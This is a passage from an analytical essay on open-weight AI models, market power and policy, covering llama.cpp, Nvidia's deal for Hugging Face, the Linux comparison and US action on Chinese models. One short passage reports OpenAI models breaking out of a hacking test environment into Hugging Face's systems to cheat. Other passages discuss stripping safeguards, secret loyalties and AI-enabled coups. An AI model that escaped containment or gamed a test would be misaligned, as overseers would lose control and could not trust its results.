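At launch, Moonshot had promised K3's weights but not released them, so people it turned away couldn't get the same model from another host. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers a small lab doesn't have enough chips for, and keep the revenue, but only if those companies have chips to spare.

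### Who writes llama.cpp

llama.cpp did the most of any program to bring open models to personal computers. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on an ordinary processor. He stored the weights at 4 bits each, which let the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, fit in a normal computer's memory. Popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on llama.cpp.

Lee and colleagues studied the 7,681 contributions that the project's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They recorded which files each contribution changed and worked out its author's employer from email addresses, profiles and core team membership. They also read company announcements and developers' blogs to learn why firms took part.

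Individuals wrote about 65% of the contributions in the first few quarters and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the core team wrote most of the rest. Individuals still write a larger share than in the Linux kernel, where volunteers write at most one change in seven. The count treats a one-line fix and a month's work alike, and many developers' profiles don't name an employer.

Much of the work companies do on llama.cpp makes it run on particular chips. By March 2026 it supported 17 kinds of hardware. The table shows the accepted contributions for the main chip makers' own systems and each system's share of downloads.

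| Chip maker | Accepted contributions | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (CUDA) | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | about 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel | about 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei | about 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | fewer than 130 | 5.5% |
| Qualcomm | fewer than 130 | 0.5% |

Apple, Huawei and Qualcomm have little or no place in the cloud market for AI chips, but they can compete with Nvidia on personal machines. Nvidia has the best-supported version of llama.cpp, though its own engineers write only a small part of the CUDA code. The core team and outsiders write most of it, and the most active single contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on it in their own time.

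Nvidia has put more effort into Vulkan, an open standard for programming any maker's graphics chips. Its engineers wrote almost none of llama.cpp's Vulkan code before late 2024 and about half of the new contributions by 2026. One of their changes uses a feature that exists only on Nvidia's hardware, and another developer immediately asked whether a version that works on every maker's chips could follow. Lee and colleagues conclude that Nvidia is steering the open alternative towards its own chips. That may be too strong, since such features are optional and other makers' chips can still use the standard code. But if the fastest code works only on Nvidia's cards, buyers will have another reason to choose them.

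The companies that make the models contribute much less to the code that runs them. In 69 model families with at least five accepted contributions each, Lee and colleagues found that the median model developer had contributed nothing to the code for its own models, and all model developers together had written 6.7% of it. The core team wrote 34.4%, so whether a new model runs on a laptop often depends on whether a few people have time to adapt it.

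In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. His company had funding from two investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, but no lasting source of income. llama.cpp kept its permissive licence. Hugging Face had already contributed the script that converts models from its site into llama.cpp's format and a feature that downloads models directly. Someone who accepts the defaults now finds, converts and loads a model through one company's tools. Lee and colleagues think this makes Hugging Face close to unavoidable.

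Anyone can still fork llama.cpp or put the same model files on another site, but a fork would start without the people who know the code best. Lee and colleagues want the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate these dependencies and governments to pay for maintenance. They also propose requiring companies that release large models to supply tested code for at least one system other than CUDA. That requirement would do the most to weaken Nvidia's hold, because companies that can afford it would pay to support other chips.

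### Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face

Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it didn't want a single investor to have too much influence. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculated that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, so Nvidia is clearly paying for the company's position among developers of open models. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models.

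In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model maker, cloud and chip. In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the deal would spread power because companies selling closed models now hold control. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) expected more competition in models and cloud computing to lower prices in those markets and leave more of the value with chip makers, above all Nvidia.

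Delangue and the analyst could both be right. Nvidia has little reason to close the site, because cheap models increase demand for the chips needed to run them. It has more reason to make sure that new models work first and fastest on its own hardware, which it could do without breaking Huang's promise.

The US Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia licensed technology from the chip company Groq and hired its top executives, and the department is reportedly also examining whether Nvidia arranged that $20 billion deal to avoid a merger review. In early December the Hugging Face purchase still needed regulators' approval, and the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027,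 according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### What a model on a laptop is worth

Neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face can remove or change a model that somebody has already downloaded. Its user pays no per-token fees and doesn't have to send her questions to anyone. The model keeps working if its developer raises prices, withdraws it or goes bankrupt. The user has her own copy, so Stallman's complaint about other people's servers doesn't apply.

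Running a model locally probably doesn't save much money. The laptop that generates seven tokens a second would need about 37 hours to generate a million. If it draws 60 watts, the electricity would cost about 40 cents at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. Hosts sold open models in 2025 for an average of 23 cents per million input tokens. Output tokens cost more, but hosts can share each chip among many customers.

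For some users, control matters more than price. Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that governments gain most from open weights, because no vendor can take back a model they hold. The American government excluded Anthropic from its contracts in February 2026 after calling it a supply-chain risk, and agencies that depended on Anthropic's closed models would have had to find a replacement. An agency running an open model on its own machines could have kept using it after a similar dispute with the developer.

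The protection is narrower than Grogan suggests. A government can keep the model it has, but that model slowly falls behind unless the developer also releases the next one. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 also takes dozens of accelerators, and the United States decides which of its chip makers' products other countries may buy. A 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop avoids the hardware problem because the owner already has the laptop.

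## Whether the software record carries over to AI

### The Linux comparison and its critics

A downloaded model gives its owner much the same control as a copy of Linux, and many supporters of open weights expect open models to follow the same path as Linux. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in a July 2024 letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He recalled that the big technology companies had each developed a closed version of Unix, and that few people at the time imagined open software could match those systems. He wrote that Linux won because it cost less and developers could change it however they liked, and he expected AI to develop in a similar way.

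He also explained that Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models wasn't its business. Meta had also spent years building apps under Apple's iPhone rules, and he didn't want another company to have that kind of hold over its AI. In Spolsky's terms, Meta wanted a cheap complement for its social networks.

Meta has since changed course. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it made open. According to the newsletter essay *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, Meta launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Llama 4, released in April 2025, will be the last of the Llama family. If IBM had stopped paying for work on Linux in 2005, Intel, Red Hat and others would have carried on with the same kernel. Llama's users, by contrast, could only wait for other companies'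 models when Meta lost interest. Alibaba and DeepSeek were already publishing good ones, so the change hurt users less than it might have.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that free tools make it easier to start a company, and that this "combats market concentration". The firm has an interest in the outcome. It described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), and cheap models would also help any start-up it funds that buys tokens. The software record supports the first claim better than the second, because open source did help people start companies but the cloud became concentrated anyway.

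The best-known criticism is *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, *Nature*, 2024), an earlier version of which circulated in 2023 as *Open (For Business)*. It examines models, data, labour, programming frameworks and computing power separately. The paper argues that even the most open projects, which publish their data and code, let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model but don't give them the means to train or run a large one. It also argues that companies use the word "open" to influence regulation, borrowing a reputation that free software earned under different conditions.

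Their paper came out two months before DeepSeek's R1, and open models have since done better in price competition than its readers might have expected. Its point about computing power has held up well, because five companies own most of the world's AI chips. Tan and colleagues start from the same gaps but are more optimistic, concluding that open models can succeed if public institutions pay for what the weights leave out.

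### What outsiders cannot do with a model

Linux improves mainly by merging contributors' changes, a method that doesn't really exist for open-weight models. When a programmer fixes a fault in Linux, she sends in a few changed lines, and once Torvalds accepts them, everyone gets the repair. A company that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model ends up with slightly different values for billions of numbers. DeepSeek can't simply add those changes to its next model, because it trains that model afresh. Thousands of people can therefore adapt the same weights without producing a better common version.

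Download counts also show how much open-weight AI depends on companies with money. In January 2026, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to Tan and colleagues. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and a comparable OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI had 170,000. Both non-profits publish their training data, but Meta did not publish Llama 3.1's. The exception is LAION, a German non-profit that makes models linking text with images or sound. One of its audio models had 14 million downloads a month. LAION trained its models on public supercomputers, so Tan and colleagues count it as evidence for their proposal.

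Models also become outdated faster than operating systems. A six-year-old copy of Linux with security fixes can still serve web pages, because the task hasn't become much harder. An old model can likewise sort customer complaints for years. But a law firm or software company using last year's model competes with firms using this year's, so the older model loses value even though it works as well as before.

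Records of what users ask and where the model fails also help developers train the next version. OpenAI collects these from its own customers. When sixteen companies host DeepSeek's weights, each sees only its own traffic, and Tan and colleagues report that little of it reaches the developer. They add that programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code on open-source projects give a closed lab the same kind of information. Google's search records gave it a similar advantage over rivals that could run the same free web server.

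Open-weight developers may also depend on closed ones, because distillation requires a steady supply of answers from another developer's model. Linux's programmers never needed continuing access to Solaris. Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation in October 2026, partly by preventing users from altering the history of a conversation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The next month, Z.ai did not release its flagship GLM-5.5 as planned. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better defences against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

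That account comes from one anonymous source, and some well-informed people doubt that distillation matters so much. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose employer would gain from blaming distillation, wrote that it couldn't explain away the performance of Kimi K3. Z.ai also still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, within days of the reported delay.

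### Where open weights do better than Linux

Nobody can recall a copy of Linux, but many open programs lose much of their value when their owner withdraws the services around them, as Huawei found with Android. An open-weight model depends less on such services, because anyone with the file, a chip and a program to run it can use it without an app store or an account. The legal right to use the model is less secure than possession of the file, however. Llama's licence lets Meta end a user's rights in some circumstances. It also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, a rule that would affect Meta's largest rivals much as MongoDB's licence affected AWS.

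Changing models can also be much easier than changing clouds, though users still have to test the results and revise prompts written for the old model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, thinks replacing the models could take months. It compares them with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from towers, but companies can modify a model, rename it and build it into other products, and the committee reasonably worries that nobody will know where it has gone.

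The committee calls the result dependence on China. That seems overstated for a company that runs the weights itself, since Beijing can't switch off its copy. It depends on China mainly for newer models, and it could get those from another country's developer if there were a good one. The committee's worry about hidden behaviour in the models is separate and harder to dismiss.

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, may also make it cheaper to leave a cloud. Suppose, for illustration, that a shop's move from AWS to Google costs £600,000, of which £360,000 pays programmers to rewrite code. If agents do that rewriting for a tenth of the price, the move costs £276,000, because the other £240,000 still goes on testing, retraining and running two systems at once. The cloud switching rate of under 1% a year mostly reflects a time before agents could rewrite code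 well. If the rate is still 1% in 2028, it will be hard to believe that programming costs kept customers from switching.

Finally, open models have sponsors that Linux lacked in its early years. The House committee reports that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Beijing wants international influence as well as sales, so it may pay for releases that no company would find profitable. In response, American officials want good American open models. With several rich sponsors, open models are less likely to lose all their funding at once.

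Each sponsor has its own reasons for being open, though, and those reasons could disappear. "I think it is necessary to be open right now," Z.ai's head of product said in an interview that Uren quotes. Chinese developers have since begun to require separate agreements with some large commercial users. Elastic and Redis similarly restricted their licenses once others were earning money from their software.

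### Power over price

The comparison with Linux works best for price, because rival hosts can sell the same weights just as rival suppliers could sell the same Linux.

An important difference is that the open model is usually a little worse. Suppose an open model gets a programming task right 70% of the time and a closed one 80%, and that each failure costs the customer $5 of a programmer's time. The open model costs 10 cents a task. The closed model saves the customer an average of 50 cents a task in failures, so its owner can charge up to 60 cents. If the next open model succeeds 78% of the time, that limit falls to 20 cents. The owner can therefore charge more only while its model is better, and it has to keep spending on research to stay ahead.

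If a failure costs $500 instead of $5, the same ten-point lead is worth $50 a task. That helps explain why closed models have kept most of the revenue on OpenRouter while losing much of the traffic. Open models limit the price of ordinary work but have much less effect where mistakes are expensive.

### Power to cut off access

On 12 June 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

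Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method, which found minor flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July both models were back. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

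No software company in the seven cases switched off a product for all its customers in an afternoon, because most customers had their own copy. Even Huawei kept the open part of Android when it lost Google's apps. Someone running an open-weight model in June would have noticed no interruption. Publication may also give some legal protection. American export rules have usually exempted published open-source code, and in early 2025 officials left open weights out of a rule on exporting AI, as Ramaswamy and Perault point out.

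The withdrawal is weaker evidence for open weights than it first appears. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's models kept working, so most customers could switch to another closed model. Open weights would matter more if the government restricted several companies at once.

A smaller episode the next month is better evidence. Some OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack code. It instead ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Another closed model would not have been a good fallback, because the companies share the same reason for caution.

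A supplier's power to refuse can also be a useful check on its customer. Anthropic was labeled a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An army with an open model and its own chips doesn't need a supplier's consent. Open weights protect all users from the company that made the model, including hospitals, newspapers and secret police forces.

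### Washington's argument over Chinese models

In 2025 American officials considered discouraging the use of Chinese models by putting their developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. They also considered issuing a security warning, or making American hosts guarantee a Chinese model's security and accept liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared the measures would stifle innovation blocked them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026 a panel of agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

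Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Michael Kratsios, a presidential technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but defended ordinary distillation and open models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

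David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the closed labs, writing that they wanted the government to eliminate their open competition. An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he had not taken part in any talks with officials about banning Chinese open models.

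OpenAI also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, as did Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and it was not among the more than 270 signatories listed on 3 August. The letter begins with the history of open-source software and promises that open weights will spread the gains of AI instead of concentrating them "in a few hands". Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, also signed, and it benefits from cheap models, as do Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent out most of the world's computing. The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after their release or easily trace modified versions.

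One argument for restricting open models is that they help hackers. That argument looked weak in July, when British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other leading models. By September, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites attacks on South Korean banks that autumn by an attacker who reportedly used a DeepSeek model. An American ban would hardly have stopped an attacker who could download the weights elsewhere.

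Downloadable weights could make a ban on Chinese models almost impossible to enforce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. That is true of a small model that runs on a laptop, but Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerators, so most people who want to use it have to pay a host to run it, and the government can easily find the hosts. The Entity List would be poorly suited to enforcing a ban, since Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 and Hugging Face could still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

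By late November the administration had made it harder to train Chinese models but had not banned Americans from using them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | The White House's voluntary framework for testing new models left released open models unrestricted |
| September | A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress |
| 15 October | Still no Entity List action against Chinese developers over distillation |
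| 19 November | A rule took effect that requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad |
| 20 November | Two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure |

The August and September entries come from Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees also proposed an American open-weight programme.

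The November rule on computing may have more effect than a ban would. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. If each new model is four months behind the leading closed models when it appears, and those models keep improving, a customer who relies only on Moonshot would be seven months behind on average with a release every six months and ten months behind with a release every year.

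Beijing may add its own restrictions. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models, because a government concerned about disorder has reason to worry about free hacking tools. In October, Beijing added some AI products to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

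A ban on Chinese models would make the American market more concentrated, at least at first, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, open or closed, have to pass safety tests before its developer can sell it in the United States. That would treat a dangerous American model like a dangerous Chinese one. Open weights would have to be tested before publication, but at that point the American government has no authority over a Chinese developer.

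### A lead of a few months

A company or government could also gain political or military power by having much more capable AI than anyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, but advanced AI could do much of their work. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally, or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust. A small group might also have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

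Open weights help most against sole access. They help less against secret loyalties, because finding a hidden behaviour among billions of numbers is difficult even for people who have the weights. Open weights could make obedient AI easier to get, since users can train away a model's refusals.

The best AI models are closed, and their developers sometimes use them for months before the public can. The history of software is of little help in judging the effects of such a lead. The newest version of Linux was always the public one, so nobody could be months ahead of it. Google ran Borg for about a decade before it published Kubernetes, a very long lead by AI standards, but this gave it cheaper data centres and no power over governments.

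How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. One rough measure is the length of the tasks AI can do, which METR finds has been doubling every five and a half months. If *L* is the open models' lag (4.4 months by Mozilla's estimate) and *D* is the doubling time, closed models can do tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. The table shows how this ratio changes if AI begins to speed up its own development while the lag in months stays the same.

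| Doubling time | Lag of 4.4 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times | 6.3 times |
| 1 month | 21 times | 256 times |

At today's pace, the lag gives the leading developer a useful commercial advantage. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month, an open model the same number of months behind would be far worse at long tasks. Open developers would have AI help too, so their lag might shrink, but they have fewer chips to run it on, so the lag might instead grow. Task length is also a crude measure of power, because even a slight advantage in hacking could matter a great deal on a particular day.

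The number of chips matters as well as the quality of the model. A government that can run a million copies of a model has an advantage over one that can run only a thousand copies of the same model. The software record does offer some guidance here, since free copies of Linux never gave small hosting companies the capacity of AWS.

The case that openness limits power is good for power over prices and fairly good for power over access, but largely untested for power that comes from a temporary lead in AI capability. If a group needed only a few weeks of superiority to take control of a country, an open model that matched theirs five months later would come too late. Open weights would do more good if AI progressed slowly, because courts, opposition parties and other governments would then have tools nearly as good as the group's.

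### Public computing, interoperability and antitrust

Most supporters of open weights want some government help, most commonly public computing. Ramaswamy and Perault propose a national institute that would give researchers and start-ups affordable access to chips, and point to New York's Empire AI and California's planned CalCompute. The industry letter contains much the same proposal. Tan and colleagues go further and want public institutions to host models permanently as well as help train them. One small example is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that uses donated computing to run models such as Switzerland's Apertus for free.

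The sums are modest so far. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of accelerator time on four public supercomputers. At $2.50 an hour, that is worth about $25 million, over four times what DeepSeek said it spent on computing for V3. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every five and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Tan and colleagues admit that the quality of the European models is unremarkable compared with Qwen or Kimi, and that earlier national projects divided the public money too thinly.

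Public computing could therefore support research and languages that companies neglect, along with a good open model a year or so behind the leaders, but probably not one at the front. The closest software precedent is mixed, since NASA gave up its own cloud but CERN still runs one on OpenStack.

Rules on interoperability are cheaper. The Open Source Initiative advises governments to buy only systems with open interfaces, so that an agency can change supplier without losing its data, and Ramaswamy and Perault endorse this advice. Models are already easy to exchange, but it is harder to replace an assistant that has kept a year of a company's corrections, permissions and connections to its email, or the database used alongside it. The Data Act and the British commitments on egress fees deal with the cost of moving data more than with the work of rebuilding the systems around it. A supplier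 that can't charge for leaving also has more reason to make leaving difficult, as Biglaiser and colleagues warned about clouds.

Antitrust law can address contracts and mergers, but it can be slow. Google's last appeal over its Android contracts ended eight years after the European Commission fined it, and an AI model released at the time of the fine would have been obsolete well before then. Regulators can review a merger before it does damage, so the American inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may matter more than a later lawsuit. Neither kind of case would do much about a lab that is simply ahead of its competitors, which is legal.

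Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose other ways to reduce the danger of a coup. They say developers should train their systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent institutions instead of a single agency or leader. With such sharing, a legislature or court could have the same closed model as the president on the day the president got it. At the 2026 lag between closed and open-weight models, it would have to wait at least four months for an open-weight equivalent.
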